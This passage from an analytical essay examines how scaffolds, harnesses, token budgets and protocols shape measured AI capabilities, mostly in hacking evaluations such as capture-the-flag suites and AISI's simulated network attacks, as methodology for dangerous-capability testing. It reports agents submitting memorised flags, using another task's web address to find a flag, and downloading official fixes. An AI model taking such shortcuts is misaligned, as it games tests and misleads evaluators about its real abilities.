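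The benchmark's creators used a crude baseline. The model could take ten actions and saw only its last five commands, with up to 500 characters of each result. Palisade showed the model the whole history, with up to 3,500 characters per result. Palisade also installed common hacking tools and used an OpenAI feature that forces the model's output into a fixed format, so that commands and flags were valid.

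The biggest improvement came from ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes its reasoning before each command. In the first version, with ten turns per challenge, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks. Having GPT-4o plan added very little. The final two tasks were solved using o1-preview, a stronger model, so the 95% is not a score for GPT-4o alone.

Extra attempts explain only part of the rise. If GPT-4o had had the same 31% chance on every task, ten attempts would have solved about 97% of them. It solved 51%, or 43 tasks, so it repeatedly failed many tasks for the same reasons. With the better scaffold, it solved 79 tasks in only five attempts. The prompt, tools and scaffold therefore account for at least 36 of the additional tasks solved, or 42 percentage points.

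Palisade also undid one change at a time in its best set-up. Without the fixed output format, it solved 8 fewer tasks. With 10 turns instead of 30, it solved 4 fewer, and removing the planning step, the extra software or the longer time limit for commands each led to 3 fewer. These losses add up to 21 tasks, far less than the 55-task gap between 26 and 81. Most of the remainder presumably comes from what Palisade left in place throughout this test, including the reason-then-act prompt and the five attempts.

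With the simple baseline scaffold, the older GPT-4 solved more tasks than GPT-4o, by 40 to 26 in one attempt and 53 to 43 in ten. Anyone comparing successive models this way would have concluded that hacking ability was falling. GPT-4o later solved 79 tasks with a better scaffold, so its baseline scores were well below what it could do. Palisade did not run GPT-4 with the better scaffold, so we don't know which model was more capable.

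Turtayev and colleagues suspected from the high scores that the models had seen the answers in training, and an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo had sometimes submitted flags from other tasks. They therefore told an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they took to mean that the tasks were easy. In a separate case, an agent working on one task found another task's flag by using a web address from that other task.

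They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that the improvement was genuine. The second conclusion seems right for GPT-4o, because a model that has memorised a flag can use it in a crude scaffold as well as in a good one. Even if we assume GPT-4o solved all nine tasks every time and drop them, its score still rises from 17 of 76 to 70 of 76. Memorisation is a more serious problem for the comparison with Gemini, which may not have seen the same material.

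### Product scaffolds against simple ones

Results on InterCode-CTF showed how much a model's score can rise when a decent scaffold replaces a crude one. Evaluators now start with better scaffolds, and recent experiments give conflicting results on how much higher the same model could still score.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each optimised their programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, so evaluators who use general-purpose scaffolds might be understating what those models can do. METR checked this in February 2026 by comparing time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

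For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, here a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. METR then randomly resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold scored higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

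When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million per task, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. A shortage of tokens therefore probably doesn't explain Claude Code's results. Larger budgets have made more of a difference in cyber tests, so this finding may not apply to them.

The comparison could still have missed a moderate gain. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, and said only that it did not expect this version to more than double the time horizon. The products are also designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though the tests had no user to reply. METR thought small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could bring moderate improvements.

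The result was very different on CORE-Bench, in which an agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper, runs the code and answers questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, compares Claude Code with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 41% |
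| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score but lowered Opus 4.1's. Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent and about 37 points above it with Claude Code. The choice of scaffold mattered little for the Sonnet models, since the newer one led by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Using a fixed scaffold thus gave a fair picture of progress between the Sonnet models but a badly misleading one for the Opus models.

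The developers then checked the failures by hand, accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had rejected, and removed one task that had become impossible. This raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The 17-point gain came from correcting the benchmark, not from better elicitation or a better model. The errors had mattered less when the top score was about 20%, because weaker agents less often found correct methods that the graders had not foreseen. Such errors can hide progress from one generation to the next.

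### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It isn't a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it offers an unusually direct test of scaffolds, because the foundation behind the benchmark ran GPT-6 Astra in two of them and published both sets of results on the same day. Scores depend on how many levels the model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures:

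| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each harness, but the first was at maximum effort and the second at high effort. Switching from the standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize also spent less to get the higher score, $18,817 for 99.9% compared with $26,098 for 62.7%.

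*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already identified the probable cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on the games. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises earlier material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text.

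OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. The two organisations disagree more about the right test than about the facts. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's model and thinks that a truly general system should manage with the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and prefers tests that match how customers use them. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because an attacker can turn on the same settings.

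Mixing the two harnesses made the progress between generations look larger than it was. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol spread after the launch. Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the rise was 55 points instead of 92. We can only guess what Sol would have scored on the same games with its reasoning kept. If its score rose in the same proportion as on the public games, it would be about 22%, and most of the rise to 99.9% would still be due to the model.

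TNW, citing *Fortune*, also reports that OpenAI changed five figures on its launch page after publication. One was Sol's score on ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Changing the reasoning level therefore doubled the older model's score, although Sol still scored far below Astra.

The chipmaker NVIDIA reports an even larger jump on the games. Its agent system, AVO, completed all 183 public levels with Claude Opus 5, scoring 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model at 30.16%. NVIDIA warns that the 70-point gap does not measure AVO's contribution, because the runs also differed in reasoning effort and evaluation set-up. Another harness, VISTA, completed the same levels with the same model, so success on them does not depend on anything specific to AVO.

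### Controlled comparisons

Most of these experiments compared only a few combinations of model and scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds and registered his hypotheses in advance. GAIA's questions are written for a general assistant and may require searching the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 of them, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct. In another, the model played a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, it wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh conversation.

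He measured the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap was the largest in the experiment. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points.

The 28-point gap calls for some caution. An error in the connection to Anthropic's service stopped many runs in the two planning scaffolds, and Starace left those runs out to get this figure. When he counted them as failures, the gap was 14 points. Counting them as failures penalises the model for a software fault, but leaving them out may change the mix of questions. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. Opus gained about equally from both planning scaffolds, which is what we would expect if the tools made the difference rather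 than the planning.

Comparisons on programming tasks have mostly found smaller effects. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects larger effects, including a difference of 11 points for GPT-5 on one programming benchmark and differences of nearly 48 points for single models on a public leaderboard.

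Some of these differences may be chance, because a model can get different scores from two identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compared the differences between harnesses with the differences between identical runs. It tested seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which the model has to fix a reported problem in real software. The models ran in three harnesses: two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else.

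On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also altered 13%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, run with four of the models, eight of the twelve score differences between harnesses were within 5 points. Scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, although scores that high leave little room for a gap.

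Liu and Han did find exceptions, in which the better harness depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode did not let the model continue when an answer hit the length limit. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Small samples can hide real effects as well as create false ones. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, but with 445 they would detect a difference of 5 points about 80% of the time. Many dangerous-capability evaluations have fewer than 100 tasks, so a developer who reports that a new scaffold made no difference may have missed a gain of 10 points.

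### Why the results conflict

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. A model can fix a software fault entirely from a command line, by reading files, editing them and running tests, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 games last so long that memory becomes decisive. But task type can't explain all of it. CORE-Bench also consists of work with code, and Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on it from using Claude Code, while METR could not measure any gain for the same model on its own tasks.

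METR and the developers of CORE-Bench compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. METR's ReAct scaffold already suited Opus 4.5, which did better with it than with Triframe in METR's preliminary runs. CORE-Agent contained detailed instructions that had suited weaker models, and its developers suspect that these hindered a stronger one. The gain from a new scaffold depends as much on the old scaffold's faults as on the new one's merits, which is probably the main reason the published gains vary so widely.

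Some of the largest gains were measured against setups that managed context poorly. Palisade's baseline hid all but the last five steps from GPT-4o, and ARC Prize's standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when it could see only 20,000 tokens at a time. On their own tasks, mini-SWE-agent did about as well as the other scaffolds without any context management, presumably because most of the work fit in the models' context windows.

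The CORE-Bench developers also suggest that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code. If companies generally do this, outside evaluators who use neutral scaffolds will understate each new model's capabilities. The evidence is mixed. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned in one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. In their own tests, Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code. But in METR's test, Codex gave GPT-5 no advantage.

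In a broader test, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Harness-Bench*) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, software and research tasks, once per combination. OpenAI's own harness, Codex, was not the best for any of the three OpenAI models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 69.8 in Codex and 73.1 in OpenClaw, an open-source product. Tuning by developers may matter for particular releases, but it does not consistently make their own harness the best one.

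Technical faults can also make a scaffold look weak. METR's scoring code at first rejected some correct answers from Claude Code and Codex because they contained spaces or line breaks. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Most of the apparent elicitation gain in such a case comes from making the test work. However, scoring faults don't explain the rise from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench, because both figures predate the corrections.

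### Whether scaffolds matter less for newer models

More capable models might need less help from prompts, tools and scaffolds. If so, the elicitation gap would shrink over time, and early tests would understate old models' capabilities more than current tests understate those of new models. Part of the rise in published scores would then be an artefact of poor early testing.

Some results suggest that more capable models depend less on their scaffold. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another, with a rank correlation of −0.76. On the easier GAIA questions, excluding failed connections, the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7.

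The pattern disappears on the harder GAIA questions. The gaps there were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejected his own prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive. Easy questions may be misleading because a strong model can answer most of them in any scaffold.

How much a score varies between scaffolds also depends on how the test awards credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average in *Harness-Bench*, which gives partial credit. That average varied by 6.6 points between harnesses, while the share of tasks Sol fully completed varied by 9.1 points. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, the ranges were 5.1 and 13.5 points. Capture-the-flag challenges give no partial credit, so cyber evaluations may be more sensitive to the scaffold than a model's average partial-credit score on other tasks suggests. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of this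 variation may be noise.

Both studies compare stronger and weaker models from roughly the same period, not successive generations, which may also differ in how their developers trained them to use tools. CORE-Bench does compare generations. Its results show the benefit of Claude Code rising from about −10 points for Opus 4.1 to 36 for Opus 4.5, and from 14 for Sonnet 4 to 18 for Sonnet 4.5. On ARC-AGI-3, better context management added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 36 to Astra's on a different set at maximum effort.

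These few pairs suggest that a newer model can lose more than an older one when a scaffold suits it badly, and they don't support the idea that scaffolds matter less with each generation. When the simple scaffold works well enough, as in METR's comparison and most of Liu and Han's, recent models gain little from a more elaborate one. None of these experiments let evaluators fully fine-tune the tested model, so they don't show how much more that would add.

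### Running an elicitation experiment

The UK AI Security Institute has a checklist for experiments like these. Researchers first choose a suitable baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They look for leakage, where answers or test material accidentally reach the model. They then fix major failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try prompting techniques that might help, such as asking it to reason step by step.

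With the simple InterCode scaffold as the baseline, almost any sensible change would have looked like a large improvement. A baseline that reflects current good practice gives a smaller but more useful estimate of how much further work can add.

Early runs can expose problems that would ruin a full experiment. When Liu and Han first gave their agents access to the web, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs downloaded the official fix from the software's public repository. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet. If they had not checked the runs, web access would have seemed to be a powerful form of elicitation.

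Evaluators can also leak information themselves by adjusting a scaffold to the tasks on which they will report its score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, drawing on the institute's protocol, recommends keeping tuning tasks separate from final tasks, setting aside two to five more tasks for exploration, and recording the settings that evaluators rejected.

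For its 2024 experiment, METR developed its agents on tasks outside the test set. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks and turned to new methods specifically to solve the remaining tasks. Palisade's 95% score is good evidence that the models could capture those flags, but they might do less well on new challenges of the same difficulty.

The institute's researchers tell one another about failed experiments as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures. Outside the institute, failures probably go unpublished more often. Tripling a score makes a more interesting paper than finding that a new scaffold changes nothing, so published gains are likely to be larger than typical ones. METR's February 2026 comparison is valuable partly because METR published it despite finding no gain.

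## Testing successive models at matched token budgets

The experiments in the previous section mostly kept the same model and varied the elicitation. To track progress in hacking, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead varies only the model, giving each one the same tasks, simple scaffold and token budget. More recently, AISI has also compared generations of models at much larger budgets. Together, these comparisons nearly fill in the four-score table from the first section.

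### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Each task has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

AISI runs each model with 2.5 million tokens per task and fits a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. It uses the curve to estimate the model's time horizon at 80% success, whereas METR used 50% in its scaffold comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

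AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. The newer doubling time is close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from METR's software tasks. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on a single release.

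Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The newer models are better at these tasks under these conditions. Evaluators kept the tasks, scaffold and token budget the same, so improvements in their elicitation can't explain the rise. Developers may have trained the newer models to work well in simple scaffolds, but under the convention in the first section, that training is part of the model. Memorised answers are also a less likely explanation here than on public benchmarks, because AISI keeps its cyber tasks private.

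The size of the rise still depends on the protocol. In the invented table, the new model led by 15 points with weak elicitation and by 30 with strong elicitation. AISI's protocol counts as weak elicitation because its token limit is low. Without the limit, the latest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Even with the token limit, the suite is no longer hard enough. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it. The suite has no tasks longer than 12 hours, where the two models might start to fail, so the upper bounds on their time horizons are very uncertain.

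### Longer runs on cyber tasks

Evaluators limit tokens, turns, time or money to keep tests affordable. These limits had little effect on scores when models stopped making progress early in a run. Older models often lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so longer runs mostly added cost without raising scores.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* tests whether this was still true. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models on hacking tasks, each ran part of their private cyber evaluations on leading models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the limit it uses for its trend, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction to sustain these long runs, and Irregular used a similar method.

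Both older and newer models did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving at larger budgets than the older ones did. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

On average, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate AISI measured, so later gains of the same size take more tokens. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At a constant rate, that is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

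AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Compaction is part of the scaffold, and longer runs might have been useless without it. But the older models had the same type of scaffold and gained less from longer runs, so the model must account for much of the ability to use them. The samples were large enough to detect this effect, but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

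### Six models on five benchmarks

Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues at AISI ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in one ReAct scaffold with the same prompts and budgets.

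The five benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (difficult medical conversations), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the scaffold showed the model whether it was right in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. With five runs per task in each condition, almost 24,000 runs were planned.

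None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, so the researchers added existing AISI results from two cyber tests. One covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other covered five models in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. AISI had collected these results under a similar protocol but with different models and only one feedback condition, so comparisons between the cyber tests and the other five benchmarks are less exact.

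For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. They then drew a cumulative success curve. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, its height at a budget of *t* tokens is:

S(*t*) = runs that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all runs.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 1, 4 and 20 million tokens, and two fail. Its success rate is then 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 20 million. One set of long runs gives a score for every smaller budget, provided the model wouldn't have worked differently under a tighter limit.

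The curve can't fall, because a success stays in the count. This overstates the performance of a model that submits a correct answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench. The effects of longer runs stayed the same.

The researchers compared the scores at their largest budgets with those at the budgets other evaluators typically use. Averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions, the gains were:

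| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual token budget made almost no difference. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is much less certain than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems. The gain amounts to about 1.4 problems, and the reported margin of error is 11 points either way.

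The gains on the coding benchmarks are small compared with the roughly 25% that AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports on the same two, mostly because McFadyen and her colleagues started from larger token budgets. AISI's figure is for an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and her colleagues started from 7.3 million on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, by which point the models had already made most of their gains.

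AISI's percentages are probably also relative gains rather than percentage points. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens. That gain covers part of the range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, and the table shows a rise of only 11.9 points over the whole range. If the 25% is also relative, it would be about 13 points on TerminalBench, where the models averaged about 66% at 10 million tokens.

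The researchers counted a curve as still rising if its final stretch implied a gain of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models' curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are also lower bounds, though much higher than those at 2.5 million.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can improve its score by solving tasks the older one couldn't, by solving the same tasks more often, or by solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and her colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it, which rules out a single lucky success. For tasks within reach, reliability is the share of runs that succeed, and efficiency depends on how many tokens the model writes before solving the task.

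They fitted each quantity against the models' release dates. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Benchmark | Change in reach | Change in reliability | Newest model's tokens per solution, relative to oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 25% |
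| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 67% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 81% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | – |
| HealthBench | +10 points | – | 51% |

The researchers conclude that progress across the benchmarks came mainly from models solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model also wrote only about a quarter as many tokens per solution, but the models in that comparison had solved different sets of tasks. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, it wrote about 40% as many, which is still a large reduction.

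This split helps explain why the budget affects the measured trend. A more efficient model can fit more useful work into 2.5 million tokens, so AISI's fixed protocol captures that improvement well. It captures new reach less well, because the gains in reach on the capture-the-flag tasks were largest on the harder tasks, which models often solve only late in a long run.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, and their scores then rose faster with additional tokens. Newer models' scores rose faster on FrontierMath and TerminalBench too, but on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the steepness of the curve had almost no relation to release date.

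Progress was also uneven within benchmarks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator with a small suite could therefore measure a faster or slower trend just by including different tasks.

Scores also depend on how evaluators spend the token budget. Letting models submit more than one answer raised average scores on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25 points if the model was told which ones were wrong and 9 if it was not.

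The researchers also estimated scores for ten independent runs that split the budget of one long run, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Average scores rose on all five benchmarks, but newer models tended to benefit less than older ones. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

The same number of extra tokens can make the difference between generations look larger or smaller, depending on how they are divided into runs. On the cyber tasks, longer runs favoured newer models. Splitting a fixed budget into many short runs would tend to favour older ones, at least on the five benchmarks checked. With only six models, the trend on any one benchmark is tentative, but it went the same way on all five.

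### The cyber trend at two budgets

AISI re-estimated its 80% cyber horizon using budgets of up to 50 million tokens. The frontier horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

H(*t*) = H(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*).

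On a base-2 logarithmic scale, a quantity that doubles every *d* days follows a straight line with slope 1/*d*. A line 60% steeper has slope 1.6/*d*, so its doubling time is *d*/1.6. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. Dividing the first range by 1.6 gives 42 to 57 days, which roughly matches the second.

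The 4.7-month figure doesn't belong in this calculation because it covers models from late 2024 to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The steeper trend covers a more recent year, in which horizons were already growing faster at the small budget. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 would give 2.9 months, which is neither AISI's old trend at a larger budget nor its new one.

The steeper slope at 50 million tokens means that newer models gained proportionally more from the extra tokens. If the larger budget had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, both lines would have had the same slope. The model and elicitation therefore interact, even on the logarithmic scale that evaluators normally use for horizons.

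The fitted lines allow a rough reconstruction of all four scores. At 2.5 million tokens, a doubling time of 79 days, the middle of The Decoder's range, means about 4.6 doublings in a year. A slope 60% steeper means about 7.4 doublings at 50 million. Working backwards from the latest horizons gives:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier a year earlier (projected) | About 5 minutes | About 5 minutes |
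| Latest frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The two 5-minute figures are projections, and the small budget's doubling time is itself uncertain. The larger budget must have helped somewhat a year earlier, since AISI and Irregular found that older models also gained from longer runs, but it probably helped much less than it does now.

Suppose an evaluator had tested the older model with 2.5 million tokens and the newer one with 50 million. The published horizon would have risen from 5 minutes to 14 hours, or 7.4 doublings. How much of that rise is attributed to the model depends on whether the model or the budget is changed first. Switching to the newer model at 2.5 million tokens adds 4.6 doublings, and raising its budget to 50 million adds the other 2.8. Raising the older model's budget first adds almost none, and switching models then adds nearly all 7.4.

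On these numbers, the older model would have reached only about 5 minutes with the larger token budget, and the newer model about 2 hours with the smaller one. Reaching 14 hours took both the newer model and the larger budget. The rise is therefore hard to attribute entirely to better elicitation, since the older models gained so little from the same tokens, or entirely to a better model, since the newer one did much worse with fewer tokens.

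AISI offers a partial explanation. For each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Older models failed most of those tasks anyway, so the limit had little effect on their scores, but it has become a more important reason for failure in newer models.

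Running out of tokens isn't the only reason models fail long tasks. If it were, this relation implies that 20 times the budget would have made the horizon at least 20 times longer. The larger budget made the frontier horizon about seven times longer, and it raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of six.

The exact figures are uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI also said then that it couldn't calculate horizons without the token limit because success rates were too high. Its newer estimates use a statistical method that can produce a horizon in such cases, but they still depend on a few long tasks and a small number of models. The 60% figure is stronger evidence that the slopes differ than of exactly how much they differ.

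A study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, found a similar effect of token budget on a single model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to AISI's tasks, though results for one model can't show whether newer models benefit more. Software tasks may behave differently, since Opus 4.5's horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled the token budget.

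### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to combine many steps into one attack. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model starts with access to a company's network, which nobody is defending. It must explore the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to another and finally copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

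No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. At 2.5 million, every generation would have had the same score of zero completed attacks. AISI can still tell weaker models apart by counting the steps they complete.

An early snapshot of Mythos Preview completed this range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, and a later one completed it in 6 of 10, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If AISI had published only the model's name, readers might have attributed the rise from 3 to 6 to better elicitation, even though AISI had tested a different set of weights.

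However, ten attempts per snapshot is a small sample. If the two snapshots were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time, given nine completions in 20 combined attempts. The later snapshot also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The range has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. The model has to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

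GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A network fault made the range easier than planned by giving the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But if Sol had the same access, the fault can't explain why only the Astra models succeeded.

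Both Astra models have perfect scores, so their success rates can't show which is better, but their time and cost per solution can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In AISI's terms, GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in reach, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra in efficiency.

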